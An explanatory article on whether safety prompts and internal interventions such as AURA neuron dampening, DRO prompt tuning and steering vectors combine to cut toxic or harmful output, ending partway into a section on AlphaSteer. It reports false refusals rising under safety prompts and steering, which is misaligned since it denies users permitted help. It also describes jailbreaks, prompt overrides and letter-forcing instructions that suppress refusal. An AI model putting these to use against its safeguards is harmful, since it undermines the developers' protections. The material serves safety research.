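# Combining safety prompts with internal model interventions: do the gains add up?

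## Two ways to make a model safer, and what it means for them to add up

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word that might come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web, and the models can reproduce the insults, threats and dangerous instructions found in that writing. Developers can try to reduce such output in two ways. One is a *safety prompt*, which is text in front of the user's input that tells the model to avoid harmful output. Studies of toxic language usually call it a pre-prompt. The other is an *internal intervention*, which changes the model's weights or activations (both explained below) and leaves the input text unchanged.

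A developer can use both a safety prompt and an internal intervention, hoping that their benefits add up. Whether they do depends partly on what happens inside the model and partly on what "add up" means, which is not obvious.

### From a prompt to the next word

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line, here in slightly simplified notation:

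h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions by copying into each one a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as comparing the running vector with a large set of stored patterns. The strength of each match, after a nonlinear function, is the activation of one *neuron*. Each neuron then adds its own stored vector to the running vector in proportion to its activation.

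Each position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model predicts the next word there. It multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If only three tokens were possible and their logits were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

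The *weights* are the numbers the model learned in training, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes from each input text.

A safety prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It adds tokens at the front, and it affects the output only through the activations those tokens produce, which later positions can read through attention. An internal intervention changes activations partway through the computation, for instance by scaling down selected neurons (neuron dampening) or by adding a fixed direction to the residual stream (a steering vector). *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point, and steering to deflecting the path.

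Changing weights and changing activations are not always distinct, though. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) note in *Whispering Experts* that multiplying a neuron's response by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the matching row of weights, and its bias, by that constant. A developer can therefore apply the change while the model runs or save it permanently in the weights.

The effects of two safeguards don't necessarily add up, even though much of the model's computation is addition. Ferrando and colleagues show that, leaving normalisation aside, the logits are a sum with one term for each attention head and each feed-forward block. But each term depends nonlinearly on what earlier layers left in the residual stream. Suppose a developer dampens a neuron that tends to fire before an insult. If the safety prompt has already reduced that neuron's activity, dampening it achieves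 little more. If the prompt was working partly through that neuron, dampening it could weaken the prompt's effect. If the two act on quite different parts of the computation, each might keep its full effect. The architecture allows all three outcomes, so only experiments can show which one occurs.

### Putting a number on toxicity

Researchers have usually measured toxic language with Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service gives a short text a score between 0 and 1, using a *classifier*, a model that learned from human-labelled examples to sort texts into categories.

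Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the standard test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, on this classifier. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawing 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity so that the rarer toxic sentences would be well represented. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. Of the roughly 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 are themselves toxic (a score of 0.5 or more). The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, generating up to 20 tokens per continuation, and the classifier scores every continuation.

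Gehman and colleagues summarise those scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the worst score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The other summary is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations crosses the 0.5 threshold. From here on, *toxicity score* means that share.

The score has a property that is easy to miss. Imagine a prompt for which each continuation has an independent chance q of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

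1 − (1 − q)^25

This comes to 93 per cent when q is 10 per cent, 72 per cent when q is 5 per cent, and 22 per cent when q is 1 per cent. A safeguard that halves q from 10 per cent to 5 therefore cuts the score for that prompt by less than a quarter. Halving q from 2 per cent to 1 cuts the score from 40 per cent to 22, a drop of well over a third. Real prompts differ widely in q, so these figures do not apply directly to a whole test set. But equal improvements in the model can still change the score by different amounts, which matters when judging whether two improvements add up.

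The classifier is also unreliable. Gehman and colleagues warned that such tools rely on swearwords and other lexical cues, and overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities or is written in African American English. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, add that it misses hostility expressed without those cues, because it scores sentences without their context. They also report that Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing versions. When another team rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts openings, around 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 had moved the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent.

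Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. Suau and colleagues had already switched to a public classifier that nobody could change while they were using it. Its agreement with Perspective was substantial but far from complete (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In their comparison, it labelled 41 per cent of texts toxic, while Perspective labelled 56 per cent. The classifier is also not fully independent of Perspective, since its training data came from Jigsaw's own collections of comments.

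It is therefore risky to compare toxicity scores between papers, but much safer to compare them within one experiment if the same classifier scored every condition on the same prompts. Even then, if the classifier misses politely worded contempt, its scores can overstate the effect of a safeguard that removes profanity but not that contempt.

### What a safeguard can break

A model that produces gibberish is not toxic, so a low toxicity score means little without some check that the model still works. The commonest check is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. The probability a model assigns to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the ones before. Perplexity turns that product into an average per token:

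perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of log p(token given earlier tokens) )

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every actual next token a probability of one tenth, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing blindly among ten equally likely options each time. Lower is better.

Suau and colleagues measure perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia text before and after the intervention. Higher perplexity on this text signals damage, but on toxic text it is the intended effect, because the intervention is meant to make such text less likely. Perplexity on Wikipedia is also a narrow check, because a model could still predict encyclopaedia prose well while getting worse at answering questions. This is presumably why the team also ran common-sense reasoning tests.

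Making a model refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, which is called *false refusal*. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill weeds in a lawn because the request contains the word "kill". Researchers measure the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

### Why anyone would use both

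A developer can write a safety prompt in minutes, change it the same afternoon, and use different ones for a children's tutor and a crime novelist, all with the same model. But a prompt is only text, and later text can override it. A hostile user can tell the model to disregard the prompt, or lead the model away from it less directly. Ostermann and colleagues also point out that a prompt's effect can depend on its exact phrasing and on how much else the model has to read.

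An internal intervention is outside the conversation, so a user cannot cancel it by typing new instructions. A change to the weights applies to every input until someone with access to the model undoes it. An intervention on activations is easier to switch off, but only whoever runs the model can do so. For the same reason, customers who reach a model only through a company's text interface can write prompts but cannot use these methods. An internal intervention can still fail, because hostile text may produce activations it was not designed for.

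Internal interventions can damage a model. Suau and colleagues found that completely silencing too many neurons wrecks a model, and they tried to avoid this with a gentler method. Ostermann and colleagues give a general reason to expect side effects: models often store several concepts in overlapping activations, so an intervention aimed at one concept can shift others. Prompts can also degrade performance, but deleting a bad prompt immediately restores the original model, while undoing a permanent edit requires a saved copy.

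The case for combining the two safeguards rests on them failing in different circumstances. If a user overrides the instruction, the internal change remains. The instruction can also provide some of the protection when the internal change has to stay mild to preserve the model's abilities. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that each safeguard keeps most of its strength when combined with the other. Ostermann and colleagues list how steering combines with other methods as an open problem in the field.

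### Three questions that sound like one

To find out, an experimenter needs four measurements: the model with neither safeguard, with the prompt only, with the internal intervention only, and with both. People then say that the combination "works", and they can mean quite different things by it:

- The pair beats the safety prompt alone.
- The pair beats whichever single safeguard is better.
- The pair reaches its *expected combined effect*, the result that the two separate effects predict.

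An invented example shows how far apart these are. The toxicity score is 40 per cent with neither safeguard, 30 per cent with only the prompt and 20 per cent with only the intervention. The prompt leaves three quarters of the original score and the intervention leaves half. Multiplying the two fractions gives three eighths, which predicts a score of 15 per cent with both safeguards.

| Score with both | Beats the prompt alone (30)? | Beats the better single safeguard (20)? | Reaches the expected effect (15)? |
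|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Yes | No | No |
| 18 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At 24 per cent, the combination is a clear improvement on the prompt alone, but the developer would do better to delete the prompt and keep only the intervention. At 18 per cent, the combination is better than either safeguard alone, but there is a *shortfall* of 3 points against the prediction. That prediction depends on the rule used to combine the two effects. If the rule were to add up the points each safeguard removes, the prediction would be 10 per cent, and even the pair at 14 per cent would fall short of it.

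The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A company that already uses a safety prompt and will keep it can reasonably ask only whether an internal change improves on it. Someone choosing from scratch should compare the pair with the better single safeguard, and should count any increases in perplexity or false refusals, which may also add up. Comparing the pair's effect with the one expected from its parts shows whether separate measurements can predict joint results. A developer with ten candidate prompts and ten candidate interventions has a hundred pairs to test, but if separate effects reliably predicted joint ones, twenty measurements and a baseline would be enough. If a pair falls short of the expected effect, the two safeguards may be catching the same outputs or interfering with each other. The pair may still be the safest option available, so a shortfall alone is no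 reason to drop it.

It is not always obvious which comparison a published figure reflects. Suau and colleagues report the reduction from the prompt and intervention together, relative to both the original model and the prompted model. They also list a score for the intervention with no prompt, but readers have to work out for each prompt how much it adds to the intervention.

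## What a safety prompt changes inside the model

A safety prompt could plausibly work in two ways. It may help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which they may often fail to do without it (the *recognition hypothesis*). Or models may already tell the two apart, and the prompt just makes them more likely to refuse (the *refusal hypothesis*). The difference matters for combining safeguards because some internal interventions also make refusal more likely. If a prompt does the same thing, using both may achieve little more than using one.

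### A test on matched questions

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to decide between these accounts. They needed harmful and harmless questions that were otherwise similar, because a model might separate the two groups by length or phrasing instead of harm. They had gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, write pairs of "How to" questions, with the same verb in both questions of a pair. For example, one pair asked how to construct a false narrative to deceive others and how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. The team dropped a pair if gpt-3.5-turbo refused to answer the harmless question, then checked the rest by hand. They kept 100 questions of each kind, with nearly equal average lengths (14.0 and 13.8 tokens).

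The team put these questions to eight open chat models with about 7 billion weights each. Two of them, llama-2-chat and codellama-instruct, had gone through extensive safety training, while most of the others had not. Each model received every question on its own and again after each of three safety prompts: the official LLaMA-2 prompt, a shortened version of it, and one adapted from the company Mistral. The team sampled 20 answers each time. For harmful questions, they ran the answers through LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, and counted any answer it labelled safe as a refusal. For harmless questions, they searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot".

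The table gives results for five of the eight models, as percentages of questions. The ranges cover the three prompts.

| Model | Harmful questions answered, no prompt | Same, with a safety prompt | Harmless questions refused, no prompt | Same, with a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10–21 |
| vicuna-v1.5 | 21 | 2–5 | 1 | 5–8 |
| orca-2 | 54 | 2–3 | 0 | 4–9 |
| mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65 | 20–55 | 0 | 0–5 |
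| openchat-3.5 | 67 | 12–29 | 0 | 1–2 |

Safety prompts reduce compliance with harmful questions, but the effect varies widely with the prompt and the model. With mistral-instruct-v0.1, the full LLaMA-2 prompt cut compliance from 65 per cent to 20, while the shortened one cut it only to 55. The short version mostly tells the model to be helpful and mentions safety in passing. The full version also lists the kinds of content to avoid. Llama-2-chat already answered none of the harmful questions, so the prompts could not reduce its compliance further, and they raised its false refusals from 4 per cent to as much as 21.

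A question counts towards these percentages if even one of its 20 answers went wrong, so they share the peculiarity of the toxicity score. Zheng and colleagues also count individual answers. Without a prompt, 52 per cent of mistral-instruct-v0.1's answers to harmful questions complied, and with the full LLaMA-2 prompt about 2 per cent did, a far larger relative drop than from 65 to 20. For llama-2-chat, false refusals rose fivefold when counted by question but only doubled when counted by answer, from 2.7 to 5.6 per cent. Anyone predicting the joint effect of two safeguards from such figures first has to choose which rate to use.

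### Evidence from the hidden states

To see what the prompts changed internally, the team recorded the *hidden state* (another name for the running vector) at the last input token, after the top layer. This vector contains thousands of numbers, so the team used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most. For each model, they pooled the vectors for harmful and harmless questions, with and without each prompt, and plotted them along the top two directions.

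Even with no safety prompt, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Each of the three safety prompts shifted both groups, and the direction of the shift was similar across prompts. The plots showed no noticeable widening of the gap between the groups, though a safety prompt should widen it if the recognition hypothesis is right.

The team then fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability of refusal from a question's position on the plot. They called the direction in which that probability rises the *refusal direction*. Safety prompts usually shifted questions partly in this direction, most clearly the harmful ones. Harmless questions tended to move towards refusal too, which fits the extra false refusals in the table. Zheng and colleagues concluded that safety prompts raise the overall tendency to refuse and do little to help the model recognise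 harmful questions.

The plots are stronger evidence for the refusal hypothesis than against the recognition hypothesis. The two plotted directions capture only 23 to 55 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, although the team also looked at the next four and saw no clearer separation. A more serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the questions were unambiguous. If a model already separates bridge-building from deception, a safety prompt can do little to improve its recognition of harm. The prompt might still help with requests whose harm is hard to judge, but this experiment couldn't have detected that.

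### Tuning a prompt along the refusal direction

If a written safety prompt pushes the model towards refusing every question, a better one would push it towards refusing only the harmful ones. Zheng and colleagues tried to build such a prompt with their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). DRO starts with the *embeddings* of an ordinary safety prompt (the vectors the model looks up for the prompt's tokens) and trains them while keeping the model's weights fixed.

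Write x₀ for a question's hidden state after the original prompt, and x₁ for its hidden state after the adjusted one. DRO reduces each to its four leading principal components, and the logistic regression converts the result into a score f(x). This score estimates the log-odds of refusal, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the probability of refusing. The adjustment has moved the question along the refusal direction by

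d = f(x₁) − f(x₀)

and the training minimises

L_refusal = −l × log σ(d) − (1 − l) × log(1 − σ(d))

Here l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) maps d to a value between 0 and 1. If a question hasn't moved, its loss is 0.69 either way. If it moves 2 units towards refusal, the loss falls to 0.13 for a harmful question and rises to 2.13 for a harmless one. Training therefore pushes harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it.

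The full objective has two further terms:

L = L_refusal + L_harm + 0.001 × L_rest

L_harm has the same form as L_refusal but uses a direction fitted to the harmfulness of the questions, so it rewards recognising whether a question is harmful. L_rest penalises changes to the hidden state outside the four components, which protects the information stored there.

Zheng and colleagues tested the tuned prompt on the first 100 items of AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Averaged over the eight models, compliance was 49.4 per cent without a prompt, 10.3 per cent with the official LLaMA-2 prompt and 1.4 per cent after DRO had tuned that prompt. False refusals on a fresh set of harmless questions fell from 7.1 per cent to 2.0 per cent, and answers to ordinary instructions were about as good as before. Nearly four fifths of the improvement over the official prompt came from one model,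 mistral-instruct-v0.1, whose compliance fell from 62 per cent to 6 per cent. Most of the other models already rarely complied with the official prompt in place.

The team also removed each loss term in turn, and the results are arguably better evidence on the two hypotheses than the plots. Without L_refusal, training rewarded only recognition of harmful questions, and AdvBench compliance stayed at 10.0 per cent. Without L_harm, compliance fell to 0.5 per cent. Training the prompt to separate harmful from harmless questions therefore did almost nothing to reduce compliance unless training also moved the harmful ones towards refusal. Without L_rest, the models still refused, but their win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 63.5 per cent to 52.6 per cent.

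DRO has features of both a prompt and an internal intervention. The adjusted vectors are so close to the originals that, for 18 of the 24 prompts the team tuned, the nearest words were exactly those of the original prompt. But users can't type the adjusted version into a chat window; they need access to the model's embeddings.

### A push that varies from token to token

The 2024 plots show one position, the last token before the answer begins, but later tokens can draw on the prompt too. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, traced this effect through whole answers. They had a model write an answer under a prompt, ran the same answer through the model again without the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

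effect of the prompt at token i = activation with the prompt − activation without it

Seen this way, prompting is a form of steering in which the model computes what to add. Steering usually adds a fixed vector at a fixed strength, whatever the token (the next section explains how researchers construct these vectors). A prompt would be equivalent only if its effect always had the same direction and size.

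The size, at least, varies a great deal. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the prompt strongly changed the activations at some tokens and barely touched them at others. The effect was stronger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could still go either way. They then built a steering method that imitates this unevenness:

new activation = old activation + α × λ(old activation) × z

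The vector z is fixed, α sets the overall strength, and λ is a small learned function that sets how much of z to add at each token. This method and a constant-strength version were both trained to reproduce the prompt's activations by intervening at a single layer, then compared at the same level of coherence. Varying the strength raised the score for how strongly the answers showed the target traits from 79.3 to 91.1 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 71.6 to 83.3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

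The assumption of a single direction also has limits. For several kinds of formatting instruction, the imitation barely improved with training, which suggests that no single vector could reproduce what the prompt did. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) came to a similar view in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*. They compared a model's hidden states for the same texts under two instructions, such as naming the topic and naming the emotion, and looked for the simplest rule that turns one set of states into the other. Adding one fixed vector to every state explained the largest share of the change in Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and other models, but it couldn't reproduce the way the states regrouped around the new task. They needed an *affine map*, which also mixes each state's dimensions, to come close to that.

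Neither of these papers tested safety prompts. If their findings carry over, a safety prompt has a similar average effect to a refusal vector, but it affects some tokens more than others and rearranges activations in ways that no fixed vector can.

### Neutral instructions can reduce refusal

A safety prompt is also an instruction, and even instructions unrelated to safety can affect refusal. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request made models of several types and sizes less likely to refuse it.

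*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures one such case using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, focusing on questions that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refuses when it can answer freely. An instruction to reply with a single letter cut a proxy for the probability of refusal from about 0.5 to about 0.05, regardless of where the instruction appeared in the input. When the experimenters disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter, the proxy rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Most of the suppression therefore remained, and refusal recovered even less in Qwen3-8B.

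The most useful result for combining safeguards comes from the ICML paper's closer look at Qwen3-1.7B, where neutral instructions appeared to shift the geometry of refusal. A steering vector built from inputs without such instructions failed to restore refusal when they were present, but vectors related to instructions rather than refusal did restore it. The result covers one small model and neutral text rather than a safety prompt, but it shows that an internal intervention can work on bare questions and fail once a prompt surrounds them. A system prompt in a real product usually contains many neutral instructions about format and tone, so its safety wording may have to offset a drop in refusals caused by the rest of the text.

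The measured difference between a model with a safety prompt and one without combines the effect of the safety wording with the effect of having more instructions. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a control condition with a neutral prompt of similar length.

### Do later models behave the same way?

All eight models in the 2024 study date from 2023. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) is the closest later counterpart, and it tests models that answer questions about images. It compares a plain instruction with a cautious one that told the model to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible in the image. On a standard set of harmless questions, abstentions rose with the cautious instruction from 0 to 32 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0 to 13 per cent for LLaVA-v1.6, and from 7 to 44 per cent for Phi-3-Vision.

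The pattern inside these models resembles the one from 2024. The image still influenced the models' computations when they abstained, so the cautious instruction had not made them ignore it. The instruction moved their hidden states towards those typical of abstention. This shift was clear in Qwen3-VL and less clear in LLaVA, while in Phi-3 the states for answered and abstained questions overlapped heavily. When Gupta and Chakraborty pushed Qwen3-VL's activations back in the opposite direction, abstentions fell from 32 to 9 per cent and correct answers rose from 63 to 81 per cent.

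They consider the abstentions largely unnecessary, but some of their own results are evidence against this. On a test with questions about objects that may not be in the picture, the same intervention on Qwen3-VL raised correct answers from 41 to 68 per cent and wrong ones from 3 to 33. So roughly half of the additional answers were mistakes that the cautious instruction had prevented. The instruction was about uncertainty, so a prompt about harmful content might act differently.

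*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate inside a model, which the refusal hypothesis requires. It extracts one direction for each. In Llama 3, pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of them, and pushing them along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2. So a prompt that made requests look more harmful to the model could also increase refusals, at least in Llama 3, and a rise in refusals alone doesn't show which of the two hypotheses is correct.

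How well a single direction describes refusal depends on the model. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) links the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 directly to stock apology phrases, but finds refusal in Qwen2.5 spread over many dimensions and harder to change with simple steering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that in a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, both the activations and the written reasoning carry refusal. Steering worked less well when the experimenters held the original reasoning fixed than when they let the model rewrite it under steering. The general result of 2024 therefore looks sound for ordinary chat models, but a single refusal direction is an incomplete description of several newer models.

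### When two pushes overlap

With orca-2, the official LLaMA-2 prompt cut the share of harmful questions answered from 54 per cent to 2 per cent. Adding a refusal vector can lower that share by at most 2 more points, however well the vector works on its own. So even if the prompt and the vector shift the model's internal representations of questions in the same direction, and those shifts add up perfectly, the measured drop could be far smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

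False refusals have much more room to increase than the safety benefit does. If both safeguards also push harmless questions towards refusal, adding the second may cause more false refusals while adding little safety. Llama-2-chat illustrates this with a safety prompt and safety training instead of a vector, a combination covered in a later section.

The overlap also depends on how the intervention works. Adding a fixed vector adds to whatever shift the prompt has already caused. Heyman and Vandeputte describe other methods that adjust their strength at each token so that the steering vector is equally present at every token. If a prompt has already moved a token's activation close to that level, such a method changes it little, and the two safeguards duplicate each other inside the model as well as in the results.

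There are also reasons to expect the duplication to be only partial. A constant vector acts on tokens that the prompt hardly affects, although Heyman and Vandeputte found that the vector's effect begins to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern in later layers. When Gupta and Chakraborty combined the cautious instruction with a further push towards abstention in Qwen3-VL, abstentions rose from 32 to 45 per cent, so the instruction alone had not produced all of the possible increase. Their comparison doesn't include the same push under the plain instruction, so it is unclear whether 13 points is the push's full effect or only part of it.

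Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals and abstentions. Refusing is not the natural way to make a text continuation less toxic, and an internal intervention for that purpose may act on neurons associated with toxic language rather than a refusal direction.

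## How internal interventions reduce toxic output

Some neurons respond more strongly to toxic text than to other text. AURA, a method Suau and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns those neurons down to make the model less toxic. They also tested AURA in combination with a range of prompts. The main alternatives are steering vectors, which push the activations in a chosen direction, and preference training, which changes the weights by showing the model better and worse continuations.

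### Finding the neurons and turning them down

AURA starts with 500 sentences labelled toxic and 2,000 labelled non-toxic, taken from a collection of Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released in 2018. The team ran each sentence through the model and recorded each feed-forward neuron's largest response to any token in the sentence. A single insult in an otherwise calm comment is therefore enough to produce a high value. They did not measure the attention layers.

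They then measured how well each neuron's peak response alone separates the toxic sentences from the rest. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUROC*, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence produces a higher peak than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron that responds to both kinds alike has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly has an AUROC of 1. The non-toxic sentences outnumber the toxic ones by four to one, but this imbalance doesn't affect the AUROC.

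AURA multiplies the neuron's response by a factor that depends on this value:

factor = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)  if AUROC is above 0.5

factor = 1  otherwise

AURA multiplies the response of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and that of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 by 0.9. The lowest factors in the tested models were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so AURA never completely silenced a neuron.

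AUROC measures what a neuron responds to, but a neuron might respond to insults in the input without making them more likely in the output. Suau and colleagues checked this in the model MPT-7B by dampening random sets of neurons. Perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed, so the neurons that AURA selects seem to help produce toxic text.

The dampening applies to the neuron's response before the nonlinear function. At that stage the response is a weighted sum of the inputs x plus a bias:

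z = w · x + b

Multiplying by 0.4 gives

0.4 × z = (0.4 × w) · x + 0.4 × b

Suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5, and the input is (1, 0.5). Its response is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which dampening by a factor of 0.4 reduces to 0.8. Multiplying the weights and bias by 0.4 instead gives weights (0.8, −0.4) and a bias of 0.2, and the same input then produces 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The two methods give the same result for every input because the factor is constant. The neuron's weights are one row of the layer's weight matrix, so a developer can save the dampening as a weight edit, and the edited model runs at its usual speed.

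### Silencing, halving or scaling

A simpler approach is to set the response of the most toxicity-related neurons to zero. In MPT-7B, the best choice of how many neurons to zero reduced the toxicity score by a factor of only 1.1. Beyond about 2,000 neurons, zeroing raised toxicity as well as perplexity. Zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 broke the model, raising its perplexity to over 1,000.

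Multiplying the selected neurons by a constant worked much better. With a factor of 0.5, the team could dampen around 4,000 neurons. The best combination of factor and number of neurons divided toxicity by 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. On this model, AURA divided toxicity by only 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34, but it doesn't require a search for the best combination. AURA can also include every neuron scoring above 0.5 because it barely changes the weak ones, whereas applying a constant factor to all of them broke the model.

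### Results without a prompt

The table shows toxicity scores (in percent) on 5,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings and perplexity on Wikipedia text. For zeroing, the team searched for the number of neurons that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping the increase in perplexity below 2.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Zeroing | AURA | Perplexity: original | Zeroing | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
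| GPT2-XL | 38.2 | 34.8 | 28.9 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2 | 34.6 | 18.0 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5 | 38.9 | 24.3 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3 | 29.0 | 18.7 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2 | 34.1 | 24.0 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 37.9 | 13.1 | 21.8 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.0 | 10.3 | 17.3 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AURA reduced toxicity in all seven models, most in Mistral-7B, where it fell by a factor of 2.2. But zeroing achieved lower toxicity and perplexity than AURA in that model. Zeroing also removed more toxicity in Llama 2, but it lowered the model's average score on five reasoning and knowledge tests from 52.9 to 48.9, while with AURA the average was 53.1.

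Mistral and Llama 2 have a newer kind of feed-forward layer, in which one set of responses gates another. Suau and colleagues suspected that this explains the reversal but did not test it. An answer would be useful because later Llama models and Gemma also have gated layers. AURA's clear lead over zeroing was in models with the older design.

AURA reduced toxicity by a much larger proportion after non-toxic openings than after toxic ones. In Falcon-7B, the score fell from 28.6 to 8.7 per cent for non-toxic openings and from 73.7 to 52.2 per cent for toxic ones. Part of that difference arises because the score counts a prompt as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation in a group had the same chance of being toxic, that chance would have fallen from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent after non-toxic openings and from 5.2 to 2.9 per cent after toxic ones. This estimate is crude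 because prompts differ, but it still suggests that AURA is less effective after toxic openings.

Human raters also found that AURA reduces toxicity, though less dramatically. They compared pairs of continuations, one from the original model and one from the dampened model. Averaged over the seven models, they judged AURA's continuation less toxic in 35 per cent of cases and the original's less toxic in 14 per cent, and found no difference in 51 per cent. They also judged AURA's continuation less coherent in 32 per cent of cases and more coherent in 14 per cent. For Llama 2, the coherence figures were 50 and 7 per cent. For most of the models, this loss of coherence barely showed in perplexity on Wikipedia.

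The largest measured loss of ability was on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where Falcon-7B's score fell from 38.2 to 22.7 per cent. Part of the drop is a scoring artefact, because the test requires an exact match and AURA made the model wordier. When asked where baseball's Orioles come from, the original model answered "Baltimore", while the model with AURA gave a full sentence ending in Baltimore, which was marked wrong. When Suau and colleagues accepted answers that contained the original model's answer, the drop shrank from 15.5 points to about 9. The artefact therefore explains around two fifths of the loss, less than the "at least half" claimed in the paper. A nine-point drop is still substantial. The average over all five tests fell much less, from 50.4 to 48.0, partly because Falcon-7B improved on a test of truthfulness.

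### Adding a direction instead

A steering vector represents a difference between two kinds of text in the model's activations. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, give the usual construction for refusal. The developer collects prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, records the activation at the last token of each, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean activation for refused prompts − mean activation for answered prompts

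While the model runs, it then adds a multiple of this vector at chosen layers:

new activation = old activation + λ × r

If each activation had two numbers, with means of (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered ones, r would be (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). Adding r at a strength λ of 0.5 would change an activation of (1, 2) to (2, 1.5), halfway between the two means. The subtraction cancels out whatever refused and answered prompts have in common, but other differences between the two sets, such as topic or length, also end up in the vector.

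The same method works for toxicity if we use toxic and non-toxic text instead of refused and answered prompts and put a minus sign before λ. Published variants differ mainly in how they obtain the direction. Ostermann and colleagues describe Activation Addition (ActAdd), which uses single pairs of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which averages over many examples to get a steadier direction. Other methods learn the vector by optimisation.

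Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took their direction from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier they trained to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activations. Subtracting that direction at every token of Llama-3.1-8B's output lowered the average toxicity rating given by the Detoxify classifier from 0.496 to 0.335. These averages use one continuation per prompt, so they aren't comparable with the toxicity scores above. Perplexity roughly doubled, from about 7 to 15.

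A constant vector affects harmless text just as much as harmful text. Sheng and colleagues tested their plain refusal vector on Llama-3.1-8B using seven *jailbreaks*, which disguise a harmful request to get round a model's safety training. The model refused every jailbreak, but the vector also cut the share of safe questions the model answered from 92 per cent to 4 per cent on XSTest, a test whose safe questions sound dangerous.

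### Steering only where it is needed

Sheng and colleagues' solution, AlphaSteer, replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation h:

new activation = h + λ × Δh

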